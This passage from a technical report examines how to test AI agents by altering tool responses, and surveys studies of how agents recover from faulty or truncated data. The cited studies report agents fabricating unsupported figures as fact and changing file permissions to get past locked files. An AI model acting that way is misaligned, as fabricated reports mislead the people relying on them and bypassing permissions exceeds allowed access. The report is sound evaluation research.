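The final grade never differed in this experiment, because the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded. A tester who compared only grades would have missed the fault. The experiment can't show how much such a fault would affect an agent, since it didn't use a model.

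Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another silent failure in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Copying the saved database files back had no effect because the program kept using a version in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the saved data. For the supply agent, a tester could check all eight stock items, the budget and the open orders against the original figures after each restoration.

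Comparing individual pairs of runs step by step requires a copy that behaves exactly like the original, but for comparing success rates over many continuations, the copy only has to give each event the same chance of happening. Exact repetition may be impossible with a commercial model service. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated three requests to one hosted model with the same random seed, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. A model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls. If the runs with and without the altered response start from the same flawed copy, comparing them is still valid, but the result describes a slightly different situation from the one in the original run.

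### Altering the response

The tester replaces the chosen response and discards everything that followed it, so the agent makes all later decisions afresh. The tester also has to decide whether to change only what the agent reads or the environment as well, and whether the change should last. For a reading of 48 instead of 52, the options are:

| What the tester alters | Real event it resembles | Repeating the query returns | Correct to order? |
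|---|---|---|---|
| One response | A stale reading | 52 | No |
| Every response about saline | A lasting fault in the tool | 48 | No |
| The stock itself | A real fall in stock | 48 | Yes |

The last two look identical to the agent, but their correct outcomes differ, so a tester who changes the stock must also change the success check.

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, altering only the history measures the direct effect of what the agent reads, with the environment held fixed. The measurement becomes misleading once the agent has acted on the response. If the agent has already ordered saline because of a reading of 48, changing the text back to 52 leaves an order that nothing in the history explains. The tester should restart from before the order, or cancel the order as well as correcting the text.

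The altered response should differ from the original in only one respect. A new format that adds three fields, for example, changes both the information in the response and its length. A third condition that adds three meaningless fields of the same length would help separate the two effects.

### Why the unaltered arm is indispensable

A recorded run is only one of many that could have followed from the same state. A failed run may succeed when the agent continues from the middle again, even though nobody has fixed anything. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured this in seven combinations of tasks and multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents share a task. For each combination, they took 50 failed and 50 successful runs, found steps with local errors and restored the state at those steps. They then continued once with the original step and once with a repaired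 version. Four of the combinations gave these results:

| System and task set | Failed runs that succeed, no repair | Failed runs that succeed, repair | Successful runs that succeed again, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% |

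When the failed GSMPlus mathematics runs were restarted without any repair, 42.1% of them succeeded. With the repair, about half succeeded, but the repair accounted for only 7.3 percentage points of that (95% interval −3.0 to 17.7) and may have made no difference. For MetaGPT, the success rate after repair was similar, but nearly all of it came from the repair. The success rate without repair varies so much between systems that an operator can't use one system's rate for another.

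Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this control into a benchmark of how well models diagnose failed runs. The runs come from a simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run, then names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step by repeating the earlier actions, and checks that every tool response is the same byte for byte. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement action and five times after its own original action, which serves as a paired placebo. The score is

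success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

To test the method, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and used the original action in both arms. The raw success rate was 27.7%, but the score was −0.6 points, close to the expected zero.

The placebo must start from the same step as the alteration, because the chance of success can depend on the step. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failed runs that rarely recovered when the agent continued from its first irreversible action. Continuations from that action succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% from random steps in the same runs. Part of this gap may come from the selection, because they chose the runs using the same continuations that produced the 3.5%. The rate can also differ between neighbouring steps. In one 44-step run, replaying the original action led to success in three of five continuations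 from step 42 and one of five from step 43.

ReplayRCA changes the agent's action instead of a tool response, but the same control works for both. The tester uses the same program to insert the original response and the altered one, so any side effect of restarting the agent occurs in both arms.

### How many continuations to run

Suppose the agent succeeds in 63% of unaltered continuations, and the operator wants to be able to detect a fall to 53%. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

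n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The calculation uses the same significance level (5%) and chance of detecting a real difference (80%) as the earlier formula. It is 7.84 × (0.233 + 0.249) / 0.01, which gives about 380 runs per arm, or 760 in total.

This assumes that every run is independent. Runs of the same task are not, because an easy task tends to succeed every time. With *m* runs per task in each arm and a correlation of ρ between them, the requirement is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If *m* is 5 and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8:

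| Fall in success | Runs per arm, all independent | Runs per arm, five per task |
|---|---|---|
| 63% to 58% | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| 63% to 53% | 380 | 680 |
| 63% to 43% | 94 | 170 |
| 63% to 33% | 40 | 71 |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if the two arms were unrelated. In a paired continuation, both arms start from the same states, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out. If the altered response lowered success equally on every task, these differences would cancel completely, and about 300 runs per arm would be enough to detect the 10-point fall. The operator won't know in advance whether the effect is equal across tasks, so a small pilot is useful to estimate how much the arms vary together.

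Pakhomov and Nijkamp made a similar calculation for an experiment they proposed but have not run. It would use 288 states from 144 tasks, with three continuations per state in each arm. They estimate that the resulting 864 continuations per arm would be equivalent to only 400 to 550 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 points.

Adding tasks is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 380 runs spread over 38 tasks provide about as much information as 136 independent runs. Learning about a single state still requires repeats from that state, and five are seldom enough. For example, the difference between four successes in five runs and one in five is not statistically significant.

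### Comparing outcomes and paths

As with the earlier measures, the tester first compares the runs' success rates and end states, then compares their paths to find where the effect appears and how long it lasts. At each later step, the tester measures the difference between runs from different arms and subtracts the ordinary variation between runs in the same arm.

Suppose that at step 4 the tool calls differ in 45% of pairs from different arms and 40% of pairs from the same arm, and that at step 9 both figures are 30%. The altered response then accounts for 5 percentage points of path divergence at step 4 and none at step 9. Its effect on the path has faded, but finding out whether the outcome has also recovered requires comparing the end states.

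### What Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro leave unchecked

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source program for finding the step that caused a failure. The user can resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool response, edit the history or change the model. The agent then makes every later decision afresh, and the program repeats this several times to estimate the chance of a bad outcome.

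Shah points out that an irrelevant early step can seem important in such a test. In a failed three-step run, for example, only step 2 might matter, and the agent might get it right half the time. Resampling step 1 and continuing from there would then fix the run half the time, because the agent also redoes step 2, while resampling step 3 would never fix it. Shah therefore assigns the failure to the latest step where resampling still clearly changes the outcome. When the tester alters a tool response, a comparison with runs that continue from the original response solves the same problem, because the agent redoes the later steps in both groups.

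Shah validated the method on artificial models with known answers and excluded tools with real side effects. The program reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Shah gives no figure, so it is unknown how accurately the program restores a real agent's state.

In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) create test cases for models that diagnose failures. They replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert one error and let the run continue. Their collection contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the collection, they kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure.

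This gives each failure a known error step, but it leaves out the errors from which agents recovered, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often a single error leads to failure. A failure after an injection also doesn't prove that the injected error caused it. If an agent fails 20% of the time from some state without any change, 1,000 harmless injections there would be followed by about 200 failures. Only a comparison with unaltered runs from the same state would show that the injections didn't cause them.

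Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Liu and colleagues do not report how often replayed runs agreed with the original runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists cues in Who&When Pro as a limitation of the benchmark, so the injected errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Common ways to get a wrong answer

A run that succeeded once may fail when repeated, even with nothing altered. In the Magentic-One runs above, only 36.7% of successful runs succeeded again when repeated this way. A tester who used only successful runs and had no unaltered arm would have attributed the failures of the other 63% to the altered response.

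Even with an unaltered arm, testing only successful runs can distort the result, because they come mostly from easier tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 36% chance, for an average of 63%. Suppose also that altering an early response lowers success by 2 points on the easy tasks and 18 on the hard ones, an average of 10. About 71% of successful runs come from the easy tasks, so a test that uses only successful runs would show a fall of 6.6 points instead of 10. Failed runs come mostly from hard tasks, so testing only those leaves little room for success to fall further. The operator should sample runs before looking at their results.

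Counting the best of several attempts also inflates the measured effect. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if any one of several replacements leads to success. If the agent would succeed in 20% of continuations anyway, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a system that improves the prompts and tools around an agent, is stricter and counts a task as fixed only if it passes twice. This reduces the inflation, but a task with a 42% chance of passing without any fix passes twice 18% of the time.

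Discarding crashed runs can distort the success rate. If 10 of 100 altered continuations crash and 54 succeed, discarding the crashes raises the measured success rate from 54% to 60%. Repeating a run is reasonable if the test equipment failed, but not if the altered response caused the crash. Comparing the number of crashes in each arm can help distinguish these causes.

A tester can also remove the effect by keeping the agent's later actions fixed. The work by Wang and colleagues includes a tool that removes or replaces one step of a recorded failure and replays the rest. This can show whether the failure depends on that step. But if the tester changes the supply agent's reading from 52 to 48 and replays the recorded actions, the agent has no opportunity to order saline, so the test will show no effect on its decisions.

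## How often agents recover from one altered response

Published experiments can give an operator some idea of what to expect from a paired continuation. Agents reached the right outcome after an altered response in as few as 2% of runs in one experiment and as many as 98% in another. These results are not directly comparable, because the researchers altered different kinds of response, gave the agents different chances to find the right data elsewhere and counted different things as recovery.

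### Explicit errors and silent faults

Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Some runs had no fault. In the others, Kraishan planned one of four:

- a timeout, where the call returns an error;
- a renamed parameter, where the tool rejects the call with an error;
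- a missing tool, where the tool disappears and the call returns an error;
- a wrong value, where the call succeeds but returns, for example, a number that is too high or a list with an item missing.

Of the 1,920 runs, 384 had no fault and 1,310 had one. Kraishan excluded the other 226 because the agent never made a call that would have triggered the fault. A judge model then read the tool response and what the agent wrote next, and classified whether the agent had treated the response as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault.

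| Response | Agent treats it as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents reacted to 91.3% of explicit errors, with almost no difference between types of error. They reacted to 58.8% of wrong values, but this overstates how many they caught, because they also reported a problem after 26.8% of normal responses. Assuming the same rate of false alarms here, the wrong value prompted a reaction in about 44% of the runs where they would not have reported a problem anyway (32.0 of 73.2 percentage points). The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample of 92 runs, so small differences in this column mean little.

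Question-answering agents show a similar pattern. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer relied on, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. Across 3,175 runs covering six kinds of alteration and three models, the agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence in fluent text.

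### Recovery without noticing

An agent that doesn't notice a fault can still recover from it. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, 87.5% of the runs still ended with the correct answer, and 54.8% did so without the agent acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. In those cases, a later search may have returned the right fact, which the agent then used.

Kraishan found that agents recovered about equally often whether they treated the response as a problem (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%). This comparison is misleading because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and among the easiest to recover from. For the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. The ratio fell to 1.3, and was no longer statistically clear, when the analysis also accounted for differences between models. Noticing may therefore help, but an operator can't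 use an agent's comments about its tools to estimate how often it recovers.

### End states and final answers

Kraishan counts a run as recovered if the environment ends in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This match rate was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking and 41.7% for three of the other models. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, it was three or four percentage points lower, which is within the ordinary variation between runs.

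Those three faults could still be harmful. The 95% interval for the fault-free rate alone runs from 53% to 73%, so the experiment could easily miss a fall of several points. The measure also leaves out the agent's report, so variant B of the supply round would count as a full recovery.

The faults also slowed agents down. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault, but they repeated exactly the same call that many times in fewer than 2% of runs. Up to 32% of runs reached the limit of 15 tool calls after a renamed parameter, compared with 23% of runs with no fault.

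In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford graded final answers instead of end states, and their results were less reassuring. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and tested nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. They classified each answer as correct, a fabrication (the agent states a wrong or unsupported value as fact) or an honest failure (the agent reports that the data are unavailable or gives no result).

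| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Fabrication | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Honest failure | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" although the tool had returned only half of them. The correct figure was $48,750, but a reader of the report would have had no reason to doubt the agent's total.

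These percentages cover only runs with a planned fault, so they don't measure how much the faults lowered success. A small model such as Llama-3.1-8B would probably fail many of the tasks even without a fault.

### Whether the result depends on the altered data

A wrong value does harm only if something later uses it. Kraishan altered the first suitable call after a set point in the run, whether or not the rest of the task needed the result. Kaynar and colleagues chose a call that the task relied on. In one experiment they kept the tool, the timing and the persistence of the fault the same, and changed only what the tool returned. Each response had 324 runs:

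| Response | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no warning | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Compared with a plain refusal, the partial data lowered correct answers by 18.5 percentage points and raised fabrications by 19.2 points, while the rate of honest failure hardly changed. Agents did worse with some of the data than with none because an agent that receives nothing has a reason to look elsewhere.

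In the main experiment, truncated data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. The true rate is probably higher, because the 324 runs include 17 in which the fault did not occur and 84 in which it left the data unchanged, for example because the result had only one row.

ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), has 400 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel, converting currencies and sending emails. The researchers required each wrong response to change the fields that later tools would use. They also intended the errors to be obvious to a careful reader, such as a negative stock count, the weather for Tokyo instead of Beijing, or a completed booking without a confirmation number.

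Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when its tools worked correctly, but only 6% when a tool returned wrong data once and would have worked on a second call. The longest tasks could include more than one such fault, but even on the simplest tasks, it completed 87 of 100 without a fault and none with one. Operators whose agents need the altered value for their next action therefore should not take reassurance from Kraishan's near-normal rates for wrong values.

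### Other evidence and other routes

The answers in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* also relied on the altered output, yet most runs ended correctly. One likely reason is that the agent could search again and find the same fact in another article. The model may also have known the answer from its training. The supply agent can't recover in either way, because it can learn a hospital's stock count only from the stock tool.

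The 87.5% comes only from successful runs, a sample that favours easier tasks. Some of those runs might have failed on a repeat even without the alteration.

*ToolGate* (2026) reports how often a wrong tool output led agents to abandon a correct answer when they could compare the output with an image. The agent gave its best answer immediately before and after a tool call. It changed to a wrong answer in 43 (13.9%) of the 309 cases where its first answer was correct and the tool's output was wrong. The figure is approximate because a model judged which outputs were wrong, but it suggests that a wrong response does less damage when the agent already has good evidence of its own.

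An alternative route can replace alternative evidence. Zhu and colleagues designed tasks with different numbers of routes and made a tool return an error permanently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had these success rates:

- 5% when no other tool could do the job, so that the correct response was to stop and report the problem;
- 68% when another tool, or a short series of tools, could replace the failed one;
- 38% when the agent had to choose between whole groups of steps;
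- 28% on the longest tasks, which had several such choices.

The 68% is close to the 74% this model reached on the same tasks without a fault. An operator who expects a tool to become unavailable can therefore learn a lot by checking whether the agent has a substitute and whether its instructions mention that substitute.

Kaynar and colleagues found a similar effect with locked files. When they blocked agents from changing a file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4 gave a correct answer in 9.7% of runs. When they allowed it, the rate rose to 81.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B only went from 0% to 4.2%. A route is useful only to an agent that can find it. (An operator may also not want an agent to change permissions whenever it meets a locked file.)

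### When the fault persists

Zhu and colleagues compared one-off and persistent faults on the same tasks, using a prompt that warned the agents about tool failures. They counted a fault as recovered if the agent successfully repeated the call, used another route or, where there was none, stopped and said so. These are averages for nine models:

| Type of fault | One-off | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
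| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong data without an error | 28% | 18% |

Agents recovered from explicit errors less than half as often when the errors persisted across calls. Persistence made less difference for wrong data, because an agent that accepts the first response doesn't repeat the call. In 554 of 609 runs in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents repeated a call at most once after it returned truncated or malformed data.

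Whether a fault persists matters less when the agent can easily work around it. Every task in that study had another route to the answer. Agents answered correctly in 60.0% of runs after timeouts, where repeating the call worked half the time, and in 58.6% after persistent "not found" errors. But after persistent "permission denied" errors, they answered correctly in only 6.6% of runs. In 78.1% of the "permission denied" runs, the agent reported that it had failed.

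These figures all describe a fault in one tool within one run. If a change to a tool lasts and the agent calls that tool many times, the agent has more chances to go wrong, as the earlier calculation for a renamed field showed.

### Changes of format, content and availability

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, compared several types of change using the same tools and seven models. Each test consisted of a single tool call. In the tests of altered responses, the model made the call, received the response and had to give the final result at once. These are the success rates, with each type of change averaged over light, medium and heavy versions:

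| What changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Names and descriptions of the tools | 91.8% |
| Error messages and execution status | 68.8% |
| Content or structure of the tool's output | 45.5% |

Changes to the output were the hardest for every model, with success rates from 32% to 57%. Success was lowest when information was missing (14.2%), but noise in the output's structure also reduced it to 46.0%. This seems to conflict with the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, where agents coped well with renamed keys and different date formats. However, the agents on their airline service desk could make further calls, while the models in ToolRobustBench had only one attempt. Some of the heavier changes also altered more than the layout.

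Some of the tests with missing information had no good answer. A human reviewer judged that the correct result could still be worked out, at least in part, from all of the light versions of the altered response, 70% of the medium ones and 35% of the heavy ones, or 68.3% overall. Zheng and colleagues compare this with the 27.8% success rate of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and conclude that models are worse than people at recovering evidence. The gap is real for the light versions, but the overall comparison favours people because the reviewer got credit for partial answers, while the models had to return the exact result. A model would also have failed if it correctly reported that the data were missing, even though that would often be the best response from a deployed agent.

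Two changes at once did more harm than either alone. At medium severity, success fell to 44.8% with pairs of changes, compared with 62.1% with only the harder change of each pair. The harm was greatest when the output contained competing values and the model also had to choose between similar tools or interpret a contradictory request. If a supplier changes both its tools' descriptions and their output, the operator should test the two changes together.

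Agents usually handle brief interruptions well. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) made tool calls fail at random during simple booking, ordering and support tasks. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 of 80 with incomplete responses and 75 of 80 with rate limits (refusals because of too many requests). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance.

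Gupta's claim that simpler agents recover better is also based only on explicit errors. An agent that only alternated between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults and made 1.2 extra calls per fault. A version that also reviewed its own failures recovered from 35 of 52 and made 1.8 extra calls per fault. These counts leave out cases where the agent accepted incomplete or outdated data.

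Operators can therefore worry least about layout changes that keep all the information and brief outages with clear error messages. Losing a tool matters more, but the agent usually notices, and a substitute can solve the problem. The most dangerous changes leave the response looking complete when part of its content is wrong or missing.

### Asking the agent to check

Kraishan found that telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected did not change how often it recovered. The test covered 480 runs, with and without extended thinking. Agents reacted to 59.6% of wrong values with this line in the prompt and 60.6% without it.

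An older experiment gave a more hopeful result. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models 300 arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator. When they added a warning that the tool could be wrong, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 81%. Gemini 1.5, which already ignored most of the wrong results, improved only from 93% to 95%. However, the models could do the arithmetic themselves and had nothing else to attend to.

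The longer warning in ToolMaze also helped. It told agents to check that fields were present, that values were reasonable and that types matched, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and told them to stop and report the problem if none did. These are the success rates of three models from 2026 with the standard prompt and with the warning:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
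|---|---|---|---|
| One-off error | 49% → 76% | 68% → 71% | 60% → 65% |
| Persistent error | 27% → 40% | 35% → 47% | 30% → 43% |
| One-off wrong data | 6% → 28% | 12% → 26% | 7% → 43% |
| Persistent wrong data | 6% → 25% | 10% → 20% | 9% → 34% |

The warning raised the average share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed across the four types of fault from 31% to 44%. This was still below the 70% to 77% that all four models completed without a fault.

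Some of the improvement may have come from allowing agents to stop. The standard prompt told them to complete every part of the task and did not mention failures, although stopping was correct when a tool failed permanently and had no substitute. In those cases, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 9% to 60%.

The kind of wrong data also differed. A negative stock count looks wrong as soon as the agent thinks about it, while a number that is 30% too high may look normal. A result from Kaynar and colleagues fits this explanation. When they told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after "permission denied" errors. It did not fall after truncated data, where it was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. The agents took the truncated data to be complete, so they were not inventing anything on purpose.

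So a general instruction to check would not help the supply agent with a reading of 48 units, but telling it to compare the figure with yesterday's report might.

### Which models the results cover

Many of the models tested are old for this field. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the two Llama models in the study by Kaynar and colleagues date from 2024. The newest model Kraishan tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025. ToolMaze covers 2026 models best, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

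The studies differ on whether the model or the type of alteration matters more. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the model mattered more. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%, depending on the alteration. Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the model did. Their faults were more varied, ranging from truncated data to a locked file, which gives the type of fault more influence. Together, the two factors explained only about 10% of the variation, so most of it came from the tasks, combinations of these factors and chance.

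A more capable model is also not safer in every respect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly twice as many correct answers as Llama-3.1-70B in that study but fabricated equally often. When it failed to give a correct answer, it fabricated one about half the time, compared with 28% for Llama-3.1-70B and 17% for DeepSeek-V4. Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a success rate 18 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a recovery rate only 5 points higher. These figures come from a line fitted to six open models from different families, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

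Longer reasoning did not clearly help either. Kraishan compared each of three reasoning models with a version from the same family without extended thinking. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about as often. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents could not write any reasoning before acting. The two findings are compatible, because a little written reasoning gives an agent the chance to notice that a result looks incomplete, but more reasoning need not help further. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agents wrote, so it would have missed any problem that a reasoning model noticed but did not mention.

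## Changes that persist in records, files and memory

After most of the faults in the previous section, an agent could check again and get the right value. Once an agent has acted on a wrong value, a second check also reflects that action. In variant C, the tool reports a stock of 48 instead of 52, and the supply agent orders 100 bags of saline at step 4. If it repeats the stock query at step 5, the tool returns 52 units on the shelf and 100 on order. Both figures are correct, and neither shows that the order was a mistake.

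The long-term effect depends on whether later runs count the pending order. Suppose the wards use two units a day and delivery takes a week. Without the error, stock would be 52 on Monday, 50 on Tuesday and 48 on Wednesday, when the agent would rightly order. An agent that counts pending orders won't order again on Wednesday, because saline is already on its way, so the mistake only moves one order forward by two days. But an agent that checks only the shelf will order again, and the hospital will end up with 100 bags too many.

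### Mutating steps in failed runs

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether errors at mutating steps, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, do more harm than errors at other steps. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or retail customers played by another model. Mutating steps made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

Their definition of a "decisive deviation" compares a run τ′ with a successful reference run τ* of the same task. If the actions match up to step t − 1 and τ′ contains an additional action at step *t*, then

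Δ_t = 1 if τ* succeeds and τ′ fails, and 0 otherwise.

The decisive deviation is the earliest difference between a successful run and a failed one, but the definition doesn't require that difference to have caused the failure. If the failed run makes a harmless extra lookup at step 3 and issues a wrong refund at step 8, step 3 counts as decisive.

For their regression, Cuadron and colleagues used totals over the whole run instead. They counted the mutating steps and the other steps in each run, then took the absolute difference from the reference run:

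log(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁ × d_mut + b₂ × d_non,

where d_mut is the difference in the number of mutating steps and d_non is the difference in the number of other steps. These are the estimated cuts in the odds of success for each additional step of difference:

| Model and tasks | Mutating step | Other step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
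| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 9% |
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, retail | 55% | 2% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two highest figures, giving 92% for airline tasks and 96% for retail. All six estimates for mutating steps were statistically significant, but only three of the estimates for other steps were. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a 96% cut in the odds leaves 0.16 to 1, or a 14% chance of success. A 19% cut leaves a 76% chance.

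A regression on observed runs can't show that the mutating steps caused the failures, because difficult tasks may lead to both more wrong steps and more failures. Part of the result also comes from how τ-bench scores runs. It checks the final state of the database, so a run with an extra refund will almost always fail, whereas an extra lookup leaves the database unchanged.

Some of the benchmark's expected solutions were also wrong. In one airline task, the expected solution included sending the customer a $150 certificate that the airline's policy didn't allow. An agent that followed the policy would have failed for taking one mutating step too few. Cuadron and colleagues corrected such errors in a new version of the benchmark, but the regression uses the original.

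The regression is least informative about wrong readings, which matter most when judging a changed tool response. It estimates the effect of extra lookups among runs with the same difference in mutating steps, so if a wrong stock reading leads to an extra order, the harm is attributed to the order and not to the reading that caused it. The low figures for other steps therefore suggest that extra lookups do little harm when they don't change what the agent does. A wrong value in a lookup could still be harmful. The step counts, like tool sequence similarity, also ignore the size of an order.

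Some runs go wrong well before their first mutating step. Shen and colleagues describe a coding run that began with an 88% chance of success. The decisive step came within the first few steps, but the agent made its first edit at step 19 and passed the point of no return at step 71. In two failed runs of another task, the decisive steps were 11 and 12, and the agent never edited the repository. An operator who watches only the mutating steps may notice a problem late, or miss it if the agent never takes one.

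### Asking for confirmation before a mutating step

SABER is also the name of a safeguard with three parts, which a second model carries out:

- before each mutating step, it describes the planned action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it;
- it reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before that step;
- it summarises earlier parts of the conversation and keeps only those most relevant to the current request.

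On the corrected benchmark, the safeguard changed success rates as follows (averages of three runs):

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |

The gains were largest for the model with the lowest initial success rate, and the small changes for GPT-5 could be due to chance. In a separate test with Qwen3 on airline tasks, reminders alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmations alone raised it to 68.7%, and both together raised it to 78.7%. On retail tasks, success was about 81% with either one alone, slightly higher than with both.

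Confirmation works well in this benchmark because the simulated customers know what they want and can refuse an unwanted cancellation. It would be less effective against a wrong tool response. For example, a ward manager who reads "Stock is 48, below the limit of 50. Order saline?" has no reason to object unless they check the shelf.

### Coding agents that inherit their own work

Files can carry an error from one task to the next. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all. The official fixes in each chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change, and 97 of the chains contain exactly three bugs. Seven models worked through the chains under three conditions:

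- **correct repository:** before each bug, the testers apply the official fixes for all earlier bugs;
- **inherited repository:** the agent continues from its own earlier changes but starts a new conversation;
- **inherited repository and conversation:** the agent also keeps its earlier messages and tool responses.

Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from a correct repository, 36.5% from an inherited one and 36.9% when they also kept the conversation. The position of the bug in the chain shows where the loss occurs. These are averages over the seven models for the chains of three:

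| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repository | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| Inherited repository | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| Inherited repository and conversation | 55.4% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

The three rates are almost equal at the first bug, when the agent has inherited nothing. Agents fixed more of the later bugs when the repository was correct, so those bugs are not harder in themselves. The experiment changes the repository but keeps the bug the same, so it supports a causal conclusion that the SABER regression can't.

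Jin and colleagues also looked at the second and third bugs that agents failed to fix in an inherited repository, and checked whether the same model had fixed them when starting from a correct one. If it had, they classified the failure as a "chain error", caused by the inherited state. Chain errors made up 318 of the 663 failures (48%). They accounted for 43% of failures on second bugs and 52% of those on third bugs. The analysis covers only the configuration in which the agent kept its full history. It probably also leaves out some of the seven models, because the success rates for all seven imply about 900 failures.

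The 48% is less certain than the difference in success rates because it compares one run with another, and agents vary from run to run. If the inherited code had no effect and an agent had a 60% chance of fixing each bug in any run, it would still fix 60% of its failed bugs in the other condition, and those failures would wrongly count as chain errors. This random variation cancels out in the average success rates, which fell by 28 points for second bugs and 43 points for third bugs.

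The results for whole chains suggest that the decline along the chain comes more from a sharp drop in success after a failed fix than from steady compounding. Agents fixed every bug in 17.0% of chains with inherited repositories, almost as often as with correct ones (20.0%). With inherited repositories, most successes on third bugs must therefore have come in chains where agents had also fixed the first two. The averages imply that they fixed the third bug about half the time or more if both earlier fixes had passed their tests, but less than 8% of the time if either had failed. A change to a tool response would then matter much less if it led an agent to write a different but working fix than if it made the fix fail.

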